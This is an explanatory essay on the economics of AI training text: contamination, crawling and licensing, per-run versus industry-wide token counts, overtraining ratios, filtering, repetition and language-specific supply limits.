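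In August 2026, a group of organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, to investigate AI companies for destroying books. They accused the companies of "starving the market" of source material and raising their rivals' costs, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026). *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, replies that destructive scanning is an efficient way to turn paper into digital text and helps companies comply with copyright law. The complaint is strongest for scarce titles, where one buyer can take every copy on sale. A competitor can still buy and scan another copy of a common title, perhaps at a higher price.

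Books contain little text compared with the web. An 80,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens, so ten million of them would total 1 trillion tokens, or 1% of the central estimate of 100 trillion usable unique tokens. A book that was never online was not part of the forecast's stock, so scanning it adds text to one company's dataset without reducing that stock.

### When the output of models gets into the supply

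A subtler objection is that the old text survives, but using it makes later text worse. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data nonrival "in principle" but argue that contamination makes it rival in practice, because one party's use can reduce what others get out of data later. The causes they list include ageing datasets, deliberate poisoning and leaked test questions.

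Machine-written text is the most familiar kind of contamination. After a company releases a model trained on the web, people publish what it writes, and the next developer's crawler, the program that collects pages, picks it up along with human writing. In the Associated Press report, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto compared training on such output to photocopying a photocopy, with some information lost each time. Fear of this has created a market for older text. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026 that the book-database company ISBNdb was promoting printed books to AI developers as free of machine-written filler. ISBNdb later said it had never launched the service.

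Training on web text does not use it up, even if the model's output later makes the web less useful to other developers. If a laboratory trains a model on the entire web but never releases the model or its output, the web is exactly as useful to the next developer as it was before. But if a model trained only on a small private collection becomes popular and its users fill the web with its prose, the next developer has a problem, even though the model was not trained on any web pages. The damage comes from publishing the output, and it would be the same whatever text the model had learned from.

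The difference matters because developers can often undo pollution. The human-written pages still exist, as do archives from before machine-written text became common. Developers have to pay for better filters, which still make mistakes, so each good token costs more. New human writing is harder to protect because it will now arrive mixed with model output.

Test questions are a better example of real rivalry. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If somebody posts the questions and answers online, later crawls may collect them, and a model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers. One careless party can spoil a benchmark for everyone this way, because its value as a test depends on secrecy. The questions remain as useful as before for training.

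A page about last year's tax rules goes out of date whether or not anyone trains on it. Poisoning means planting pages to corrupt the models trained on them. It adds bad text to the supply but leaves the good text intact. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas themselves write that data "does not depreciate through use" and that several producers can use it at once without depleting it. Their practical rivalry is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's claim, and "contamination" is a better name for it than "running out".

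### Sites that close and licences that exclude

Fetching a page does use a little of the server's capacity. If ten companies' crawlers each fetch all 10 million pages of a forum once a month, the forum has to answer 100 million requests a month, or about 39 every second. The owner pays to serve crawlers that never post replies or look at advertisements, and may decide to block them altogether.

In that case, one company's use has left less for others because of the owner's decision. This is the closest ordinary web text comes to being depleted like an overfished sea. But the scarce resource is server capacity, which training does not use. Once a company has its copy, it can train a hundred models without contacting the forum again. If one crawler fetched the pages for all ten companies, the load would fall by 90%. Common Crawl's free archive already makes such sharing possible.

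Owners have other reasons to close their sites, such as wanting payment. Restrictions on crawling have spread so widely that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say data has become "effectively excludable". The timing is unfair to newcomers. O'Brien notes that owners often tried to shut AI companies out only after the companies had taken the text. A company that copied a forum in 2022 still has its copy, while a start-up founded in 2026 may be blocked from making one. The supply of text has shrunk for the start-up, but the forum's owner could restore it in an afternoon by changing a setting, because the text still exists.

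Exclusive licences also show that training does not use text up. A publisher that grants one AI company exclusive use of its archive promises not to license it to anyone else. A buyer of a barrel of oil needs no such promise, because the seller cannot sell the same barrel again. Jones and Tonetti make this point about consumers who cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm. They write that the difficulty arises purely from nonrivalry, since "a given apple can only be eaten once". Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most licences for training data are non-exclusive, and that a buyer who wants exclusivity pays extra.

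They also note that a buyer can't judge a dataset's quality without examining it, and anyone who can examine it can copy it. Oil traders don't have this problem because they can hand over a sample and still sell the rest of the cargo. A publisher who shows a buyer the whole archive has in effect already delivered it, so owners guard their text closely, even from likely customers.

### Whether one firm's data is any use to another

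In the essay for the CGO, Rinehart objects to Jones and Tonetti on different grounds, accepting that a second firm can use the same data but doubting that it would gain much. Economists call an asset specific if it is worth far more inside one company or relationship than outside it, and Rinehart argues that most data is specific in this sense.

One of the essay's examples comes from Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University's law school, who asked people in the technology industry what they could build with data exported from Facebook. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that rebuilding Facebook from it would be like using furniture to reproduce the office building it came from. The export contained too little information to recreate the service and was too specific to Facebook to be useful for much else. Another example is the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars. Assessors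 valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but the programme was expected to be hard to sell, according to an official report in the case, because another company would struggle to merge it into its own.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a number α (alpha) sets how much a firm's own data matters compared with data from other firms. If α is 1, other firms' data is useless to it. In the simple version in the working paper, setting α to 1 still leaves a usable equation, in which each firm learns only from its own customers, so Rinehart's claim that the model stops working is too strong for that version. But the gains from sharing data disappear, which removes much of the case for policies that encourage sharing.

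This objection is about how much others benefit from shared data, and it doesn't challenge the claim that use leaves data intact. The Caesars customer list would be unchanged after ten companies had tried it and given up. Even as a point about the benefit of sharing, the objection is weak for general web text. People write public web pages for strangers, in a language they share with millions, and any company's model can learn grammar, chemistry or French history from them. Many developers do train on the same Common Crawl pages.

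Rinehart's point is stronger against OpenMined's reply, repeated by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, that AI has used only a tiny fraction of the world's data. Much of the rest must be booking records, sensor readings and transaction logs, which, like the Caesars list, are valuable to one company but would teach a general language model very little. Private letters, internal reports and unpublished manuscripts are much more like web text, and could be useful to a developer if their owners ever agreed.

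## Why the limit is counted per run and not across the industry

Text is nonrival, meaning that one laboratory's use of a page leaves it available to the others. If ten laboratories each train a model on 30 trillion tokens from the same web, their runs process 300 trillion tokens in total, which equals Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock. The industry has not used up its text, though, because that total counts the same pages up to ten times.

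How much unique text the laboratories have used between them depends on how far their datasets overlap. Suppose ten laboratories each choose 30 trillion tokens from a stock of 100 trillion usable unique tokens, the central estimate. If they filter the web in much the same way, they might have 29.8 trillion tokens in common and each add 0.2 trillion that no other laboratory chose, for a total of 31.8 trillion unique tokens. If each laboratory instead picked its tokens at random, the chance that all ten missed a given page would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so together they would have used about 97 trillion.

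| The ten datasets | Total processed | Unique text that at least one laboratory has read | Unique text available to an eleventh laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 each, nearly identical | 300 | 31.8 | 100 |
| 30 each, picked at random | 300 | 97 | 100 |
| 10 each, no overlap | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The industry-wide total can reach 300 trillion when no model has trained on most of the web, yet be only 100 trillion when one model has trained on every page. The last column is the same in every case.

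Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, measured this kind of double counting in public web datasets. They pooled seven Arabic datasets from different research groups and kept one copy of each set of nearly identical documents. This reduced the total from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion. Turkish fell from 307.2 to 167.6 billion and Hindi from 130.3 to 76.2 billion. Adding up the dataset sizes therefore overstated the amount of distinct text by roughly 70 to 80%, though some of the repeats were within a single dataset.

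The datasets were far from identical, however. Only 54.1 billion of the 177.8 billion Arabic tokens appeared in more than one. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, 88% of documents have no near match in the larger German datasets used for comparison. Datasets built from the same source can also differ. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes two quality filters applied to one Common Crawl snapshot, and only 368 websites appear in both filters' lists of the top 1,000. Different programs for extracting plain text from web pages also lead to different selections, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026). Ten real laboratories would probably fall between the first two rows of the table.

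### What the industry total measures

The total of 300 trillion tokens does say something about computation, since a token costs six operations per parameter whether or not another laboratory has already trained on it. If all ten models use 100 billion parameters per token, their training takes

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If each model had 10 billion parameters, training on the same 300 trillion tokens would take a tenth of that computation. So the token total is an incomplete measure even of computation unless we multiply each run's tokens by the size of its model. For example, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the training-data summaries of eleven models, which the European Union's AI Act requires. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the small open model SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters,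 all list more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

Ten runs on 30 trillion tokens each do not add up to one run on 300 trillion. Each model starts pretraining with random weights, so all text is new to it, even if earlier models were trained on the same pages. Each of the ten models reaches the loss that goes with 30 trillion tokens, and the other nine runs don't lower it.

At 20 tokens per parameter, one run on 300 trillion tokens also takes ten times as much compute as ten runs on 30 trillion tokens each. Each smaller run trains a model of 1.5 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger run trains a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens, so it takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

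If the limit applied to the industry's total, developers would already have passed it. The disclosed datasets for Llama 3, Qwen3 and the two DeepSeek-V4 models total 15 + 36 + 32 + 33 = 116 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of all usable unique text on the web. Some of those tokens are code or come from outside the web, but the sum covers only four runs and includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

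### Reuse inside one laboratory

The same error can arise within a single company. A laboratory that trains a new model from scratch can train it on text it has used before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text from Common Crawl, and the company's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra contain the same sentence with only the model's name changed. OpenAI therefore used the same source for all three models, though the summaries don't show how many pages the three datasets share.

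Most of a laboratory's research computation never goes into a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs that produced its released models. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic text, basic research and models that the companies never released.

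These are shares of money, so a final run that takes 10% of the budget does not imply that the laboratory processed ten times as many tokens as the run did. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar buys fewer operations, and some of the budget pays for generating text instead of training on it. But many experiments train models, and developers have good reason to use samples of the text planned for the final run. A laboratory with a dataset of 30 trillion tokens might run 200 experiments on 100 billion tokens each, then train two full-size models on the whole dataset and release only the second. It would process 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 trillion tokens in total, and the dataset would still contain 30 trillion.

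The experiments behind Chinchilla show the pattern at a smaller scale. The 400-odd test models were each trained on at least 5 billion tokens, so together they must have processed at least 2 trillion, more than the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla itself. All of them drew on the same collection of text, but no model was trained on the same text twice.

### A ceiling that the laboratories share

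Training on public text does not use it up, so one laboratory's run leaves just as much for the others. Suppose that 100 trillion unique tokens exist, laboratory A wants 120 trillion, and laboratory B wants 30 trillion. A is 20 trillion short whether or not B exists, and B can still use all 30 trillion even if A finished training a year earlier. Another hundred laboratories of B's size would not change either result. A new company brings the date of full utilisation closer only if its run uses more unique text than any other.

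The largest run meets the limit first, while smaller runs can keep growing. A shortage of chips works differently, because a rich laboratory can outbid a poor one and leave it with fewer. Once the leading laboratory has used all the usable public text, it cannot extend its lead by adding more, but a laboratory that has used less can still catch up in the amount of text it trains on. If both have access to the same pages, both have about the same ceiling.

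The documents that laboratories publish suggest that they train on much of the same text. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected billions of web pages since 2008. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), it supplied the vast majority of the training data for the original model behind ChatGPT. Common Crawl lists datasets derived from its archive, including Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb, and RefinedWeb, which was used for the Falcon models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl as a notable source. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, reporting on an investigation by The Atlantic, also names Google, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as users.

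Two laboratories that both use Common Crawl may have trained on different pages. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions of its archive, and most developers don't state which ones they used. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, complains about this omission in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Outsiders can measure how much open datasets overlap, as Alrashed and Orabona did, but they can't do the same for the closed laboratories' datasets.

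### Do similar models point to similar text?

In his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue argues that leading models have felt "eerily similar" because laboratories trained them on "substantially the same internet". Depue has worked at OpenAI, so his opinion is informed, but the essay offers no measurements. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how alike models are, and they provide stronger evidence that models are similar than that shared training data is the cause.

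The clearest evidence comes from mistakes, since two good models will agree on correct answers whatever text they were trained on. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

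Random choice is a weak standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they calculated how often the two should make the same mistake, given each model's error rate and how far the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. They also measured how alike each pair wrote by testing how much better a program could compress the two models' answers to open-ended questions together than separately, since shared patterns make joint compression more efficient. On a scale where 0 is the expected level of shared mistakes and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 on average, while those that wrote least alike scored 0.086, still more than expected.

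Resemblance in open-ended writing is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar in meaning different models' answers to the same prompts were, and the averages for pairs of models ranged from 71% to 82%. They suggested shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but could not check either. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to one prompt will look somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the earlier paper's threshold for convergence. The pairs in the earlier paper passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some resemblance remains, but nobody has compared it with how similar people's answers to the same prompts are.

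Shared text is only one possible cause of similar errors across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as an explanation, along with similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. Architecture alone can produce some kinds of similarity. When *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models, untrained models with random weights scored 0.86 for similarity and trained ones scored 0.61.

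Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, give Depue's explanation some support by tracing a model's habits to pretraining. They took a pretrained Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model wrote about a river instead in 48% of its answers, so the preference evidently existed before this training. But a phrase's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict the model's habits, and an experiment on one pretrained model can't show why models from different companies agree.

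Shared text also doesn't make models identical. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), copies of the same model that started from different random weights could end training with predictions for some tokens that were further apart than at the start. Models may also agree because their texts, though different, describe the same world and contain the same popular misconceptions. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls separating this explanation from shared text an open question, since fully independent datasets are unattainable at the scale of current models. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one design several times on the same text and several times on separate texts.

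The limit should be counted per run however much text models share, because ten models trained on the same pages would face the same limit as ten that shared none. Research on errors also shows that the industry's combined training text is of little use to any single model, or even to a group of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3% right, less than the best model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

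### Continued training: follow the weights

Counting by run works well as long as each run starts with random weights, but developers often train an existing model further. If this second stage counts as a separate run with its own dataset, the result is misleading.

Suppose a developer takes a model trained on one pass over 30 trillion tokens and continues training it on another 10 trillion, 8 trillion of which were in the first dataset. Those 8 trillion tokens are repeats because the weights were already trained on them. The finished model has been trained on 40 trillion tokens, 32 trillion of them unique. If the developer had started the second stage from fresh weights instead, all 10 trillion tokens would have counted as unique, and the run would have been far from any limit.

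The count should therefore include all the text used to train the weights since they were randomly initialized, regardless of how many stages the training had or which companies carried them out. Fortier and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1, so Tülu's count should include the text Meta used.

Adding up the training tokens of models that share a base counts the base's tokens more than once. If one developer trains the 30-trillion-token model on 5 trillion tokens of law and another trains a copy of it on 5 trillion tokens of medicine, each finished model has been trained on 35 trillion. The sum is 70 trillion, but the computers processed only 40 trillion, because the first stage happened once. Denain and Wu avoid this double counting in their estimates of computation by counting a base model once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned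 version.

Models with a common ancestor also tend to behave alike. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model that handles images agreed with a text-only Llama on 97% of the questions both got wrong, probably because Meta built the first on the second.

### A student that learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Denain and Wu report that it involved more than 13 million exchanges. If each exchange had about 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 13 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 30-trillion-token dataset.

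The student's weights were trained on 13 billion tokens of Claude's writing and on none of the text used to train Claude. A student trained on nothing else would have used no public human text, so the limit on that text would not constrain its run.

The teacher's training text isn't counted in the student's dataset, even though the student benefits from it. It does belong in a count of all the human text a model ultimately depends on. But adding it to the student's dataset would give the wrong answer about whether the student's developer can find enough text for the run. It would also imply that the student had already trained on the teacher's 30 trillion tokens, when it could still train on every one of them for the first time.

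In another form of distillation, the student is trained on ordinary web pages to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These pages do count towards the student's total, because they are human text that its own weights have processed.

### Private text that no run can combine

Adding up the industry's datasets exaggerates how much public text developers have used. For private text, everyone's combined holdings are larger than the amount any one developer can use.

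Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram contain about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps contain a similar number. This text is divided among rival owners.

Laboratories already have different private sources. Anthropic's *Model training notice* mentions datasets, some of them not public, that the company buys or gets through agreements. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists data from partners and from its own users. Meta also reports training on user data, according to Maynard.

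If five laboratories can all use the same 100 trillion public tokens, and each also owns 40 trillion private ones, the industry has 100 + 5 × 40 = 300 trillion unique tokens, but no laboratory can train on more than 140 trillion of them. If two of the laboratories merged, the new company could use 180 trillion. The extra 40 trillion would all be private text, because both laboratories already had all the public text. If the five instead licensed their private text to one another, each could train on the full 300 trillion.

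As private text becomes a larger part of training, laboratories will differ more in how much text they can use. Depue expects their models to diverge as well, once they train on collections that competitors don't have. The largest run might then no longer be the first to run short. A laboratory that wants 130 trillion tokens but has little beyond the public web would run short before one that wants 150 trillion and can use 180 trillion.

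## Why different runs meet the limit at different points

Two laboratories with the same text can differ in whether they have enough of it. In Epoch AI's list, Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3 took about the same computation to train, 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the entire supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. If they had been right, the supply would have been nearly three times what Falcon needed but two-thirds of what DeepSeek needed.

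The point at which a run meets the limit depends on how much text it needs and how much of the available text is worth using. Developers need different amounts of text for the same amount of computation, and the amount worth using also varies between runs.

### How many tokens a budget calls for

The forecast's projection from computation assumed 20 tokens per parameter. With any other ratio r, the same steps give

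D = √(rC/6).

For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, the formula gives √(400 × 3.4 × 10²⁴ / 6), or about 15 trillion tokens.

The amount of text a run needs grows with the square root of the product of its computation and r, the number of training tokens per parameter. Quadrupling either one while the other stays fixed therefore doubles the text needed. With a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run at 20 tokens per parameter needs 41 trillion tokens, well under the central estimate of 100 trillion usable unique tokens. At 240 tokens per parameter, a run with the same budget needs 141 trillion, which is more than that estimate.

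The same formula gives the computation at which a run reaches 400 trillion tokens, the point where the two curves in the forecast cross:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters in use | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 240 | 1.7 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |

The first run uses twelve times as much computation as the last. If training computation grows fourfold each year, a developer who trains on 240 tokens per parameter reaches the limit about 21 months before one who trains on 20. Even the smallest run in the table uses about a hundred times as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

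### Why developers choose different ratios

A developer may choose a high ratio of training tokens to parameters to make the finished model cheap to run. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is compute-optimal. As a rough rule, a run at ten times the compute-optimal ratio needs about twice the computation to reach the same loss. The developer could therefore reach about the same loss with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 200 tokens per parameter, by training a model of 45 billion parameters on 8.9 trillion tokens.

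Each token that a finished model reads or writes takes about 2N operations, so the smaller model uses about 110 billion fewer operations per token. After roughly 11 trillion tokens of use, these savings equal the extra computation spent on training. A developer who expects more use than that has a good reason to overtrain, while someone training a model for a single experiment does not. Overtraining the smaller model to the same quality takes more than four times as much text.

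Models that use only some of their parameters on each token may also call for a higher ratio. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) explains that the N in C = 6ND is therefore the number of active parameters, those the model uses on a given token, rather than the total it stores. Kimi K2, for example, stores 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

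A sparse model's extra stored parameters lower the loss without adding computation. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Suppose a sparse model with N active parameters performs as well as a dense model with mN parameters. The model-size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula then becomes A/(mN)^α. If α and β are equal, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters, D/N, that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation is m times as high as for a dense model. The stored parameters have already reduced the error from small model size, so the developer gains more by using additional computation to train on more text.

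Nobody knows m precisely for the largest models. Curves in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) suggest that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about 3 times the dense ratio for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token, and about 6 times for one that uses a thirtieth. The dense ratio may be higher than 20 in large runs. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, at 39 tokens per parameter, and Meta's experiments pointed to a similar optimum. If the dense ratio is 40, the best ratios for the two sparse designs are about 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because they combine results from two groups that used different data, and the runs in the table above are far larger than any that either group tested.

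If they are roughly right, they change what counts as overtraining. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with public weights grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to August 2025. By then, recent models had about 20 times the data that the 2022 rule recommends. Kimi K2's developers needed the same amount of text either way, but at 484 tokens per active parameter, the model looks overtrained by a factor of 24 against the 2022 rule's ratio of 20 and by a factor of only two against a ratio of 240.

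Hardware affects the choice too. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of sparse models and found that, for a fixed number of useful operations, the loss fell as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their data. But a real cluster performs fewer useful operations per day on very sparse models, partly because its chips spend more time exchanging data. For a cluster of four machines running for five days, the best model was therefore not the sparsest one. Two developers with the same number of chips could want different amounts of text because one has a faster network.

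### How strict a filter a run can afford

According to the forecast, developers can use an estimated 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text. The best share to use also depends on how many tokens the run needs.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a loosely filtered collection of web pages, with DCLM-baseline, the 10% of RefinedWeb documents that a classifier scored highest for quality. For the same number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM-baseline produced better models than one pass over RefinedWeb. The result held at several training budgets.

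The point at which a run meets the limit depends partly on the training recipe. Weight decay, for example, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise passages it sees repeatedly. Fang and colleagues trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from the strict set and scored them on 22 tasks. The score was 0.550 when every token was new, and fell to 0.489 when the model made ten passes over a tenth as much unique text. Doubling the weight decay in the repeated run raised the score to 0.523.

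Runs differ in how many times they can repeat the strict set before the loose set becomes the better choice. For the same number of tokens seen, larger models reached that point after fewer repeats. Runs with many tokens per parameter could repeat the strict set more times. An overtrained run needs more tokens than a compute-optimal run with the same computation, but it can also get more of them by repeating good text.

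Suppose a strict filter leaves 10 trillion tokens of the web and a loose one leaves 100 trillion. A developer who needs 100 trillion tokens can make ten passes over the strict set, and the experiments suggest this is better than one pass over the loose set, if the results hold at hundreds of times the scale. A developer who needs 400 trillion would have to make 40 passes over the strict set or four over the loose one. Fang and colleagues expect the looser filter to work better when text is much scarcer than computation. The usable stock would then be 10 trillion unique tokens for the first developer and 100 trillion for the second, even though both started from the same web.

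They found a similar pattern when they chose documents individually. When they selected 138 billion tokens from 3.8 trillion, they got the best results by taking one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents. When they had only 280 billion tokens to select from, many of them duplicates, they did better by including up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest. The better method scored only slightly higher on the 22 tasks, with 46.1 against 46.0 in the first case and 41.2 against 40.4 in the second.

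### When two texts count as one

Developers usually remove copies of the same page before training, and counting the remaining tokens as unique assumes that the remaining text is all new to the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that this assumption becomes less accurate as models improve, because a capable model learns much the same thing from two texts that express the same meaning in different words.

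Researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. They then calculated the direction in which training on each version would move a model's weights. In small models, the directions for a page and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. The directions for a page and its translation became more similar as models became more capable.

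Large datasets also contain more texts that resemble each other. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. In small samples, this distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million documents, it shrank much faster. In a collection of synthetic text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size, so developers who generate more text may gain fewer distinct ideas than they would expect from the token count.

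Their theory gives a formula for what such repetition costs. If a run reads n documents drawn from K distinct meanings, the number of documents that teach it something independent is roughly

n / (1 + ρn/K),

where ρ (rho) measures how similarly the model responds to texts with the same meaning, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identically. Take a billion documents with 100 million distinct meanings. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth 500 million independent documents. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 167 million. Reading more documents from the same pool can never raise the total above K/ρ, so the ceiling is lower for the more capable model.

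Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases, so they used exact copies instead. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The smallest models did only slightly worse than models that had nearly unlimited new text, but the gap widened as model size increased.

Part of this is unsurprising, because the larger models were trained on more tokens, as the 20-to-1 rule requires, and so saw each document more often. But a formula based only on the number of repeats badly underestimated the damage in the largest run on the smallest pool, which suggests that each repeat also harms larger models more. The experiments used exact copies in place of paraphrases, which makes the results pessimistic, according to the paper. A translation, for example, may repeat the facts in a page and still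 teach a model something about the other language. The experiments make it likely that 100 trillion unique tokens are worth less to a larger model than to a smaller one, but they don't show how much less at the scale of current models.

### How trial runs can hide a shortage

Before an expensive run, developers usually test their choice of text in small runs, where a scarce source can look plentiful. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of legal text and wants it to make up 10% of training. A trial on 300 billion tokens uses 30 billion legal tokens, or 3% of the collection. The full run on 30 trillion tokens needs 3 trillion, so it goes through the collection three times. A trial with the same percentages as the full run doesn't reveal this repetition.

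Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how far such trials can mislead. They mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing 117 million tokens, with ordinary web pages, of which they had as many as they needed. For each training budget, they searched for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia text. The results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters were as follows, with the number of passes calculated from the other columns:

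| Tokens seen in training | Best share of WikiText | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 |

A developer who ran only the smallest trial would conclude that the model should train on nothing but WikiText. In the full run, that would mean 32 passes over the same articles, when the best number of passes was about five.

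Zhou and colleagues reduce the error by shrinking the source in proportion to the trial. For a trial one-sixteenth the length of the full run, they keep only a sixteenth of WikiText, so any given mixture repeats it as often as the full run would. From a single such trial, they estimated that the best mixture was 5% WikiText. The correct figure was 15%, so they were off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. A developer who doesn't shrink the source can run trials of several lengths and extrapolate the trend, which eventually gives a better answer but uses far more computation.

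The correction failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. A sixteenth of WikiText was too little text for that model to learn from. At the full training budget, it did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, while the largest model did best with five, so the useful number of repeats depended on model size even with the same source and budget. These runs were tiny by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues judged mixtures only by their loss on text similar to the scarce source. A developer who cares about other abilities might prefer a different mixture.

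### A run that needs mostly Chinese text

A run can reach the limit for one kind of text while the total stock is still ample. If a developer wants a share s of the training tokens to come from a source with S unique tokens, and is willing to use each one k times, the largest possible run is

D = kS/s.

Chinese is a disputed example. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the internet tracker W3Techs puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. At that share, the central estimate of 100 trillion usable tokens would include 1.3 trillion tokens of Chinese.

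This estimate is probably too low. W3Techs counts websites, which vary enormously in how much text they hold. Epoch AI's list also includes SkyPile, a 2023 dataset of 6 trillion tokens, about half of them Chinese. One company had therefore collected roughly 3 trillion Chinese tokens, more than twice what the 1.3% figure implies for the whole usable web, although it may have filtered them less strictly.

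With three passes over the Chinese text, the largest possible runs would be:

| Share of the run in Chinese | With 1.3 trillion unique Chinese tokens | With 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 50% | 7.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10% | 39 trillion | 90 trillion |

On the lower estimate, a run trained on half Chinese text reaches its limit at 7.8 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, that takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. A run needs thousands of times more compute to reach 400 trillion tokens in any language.

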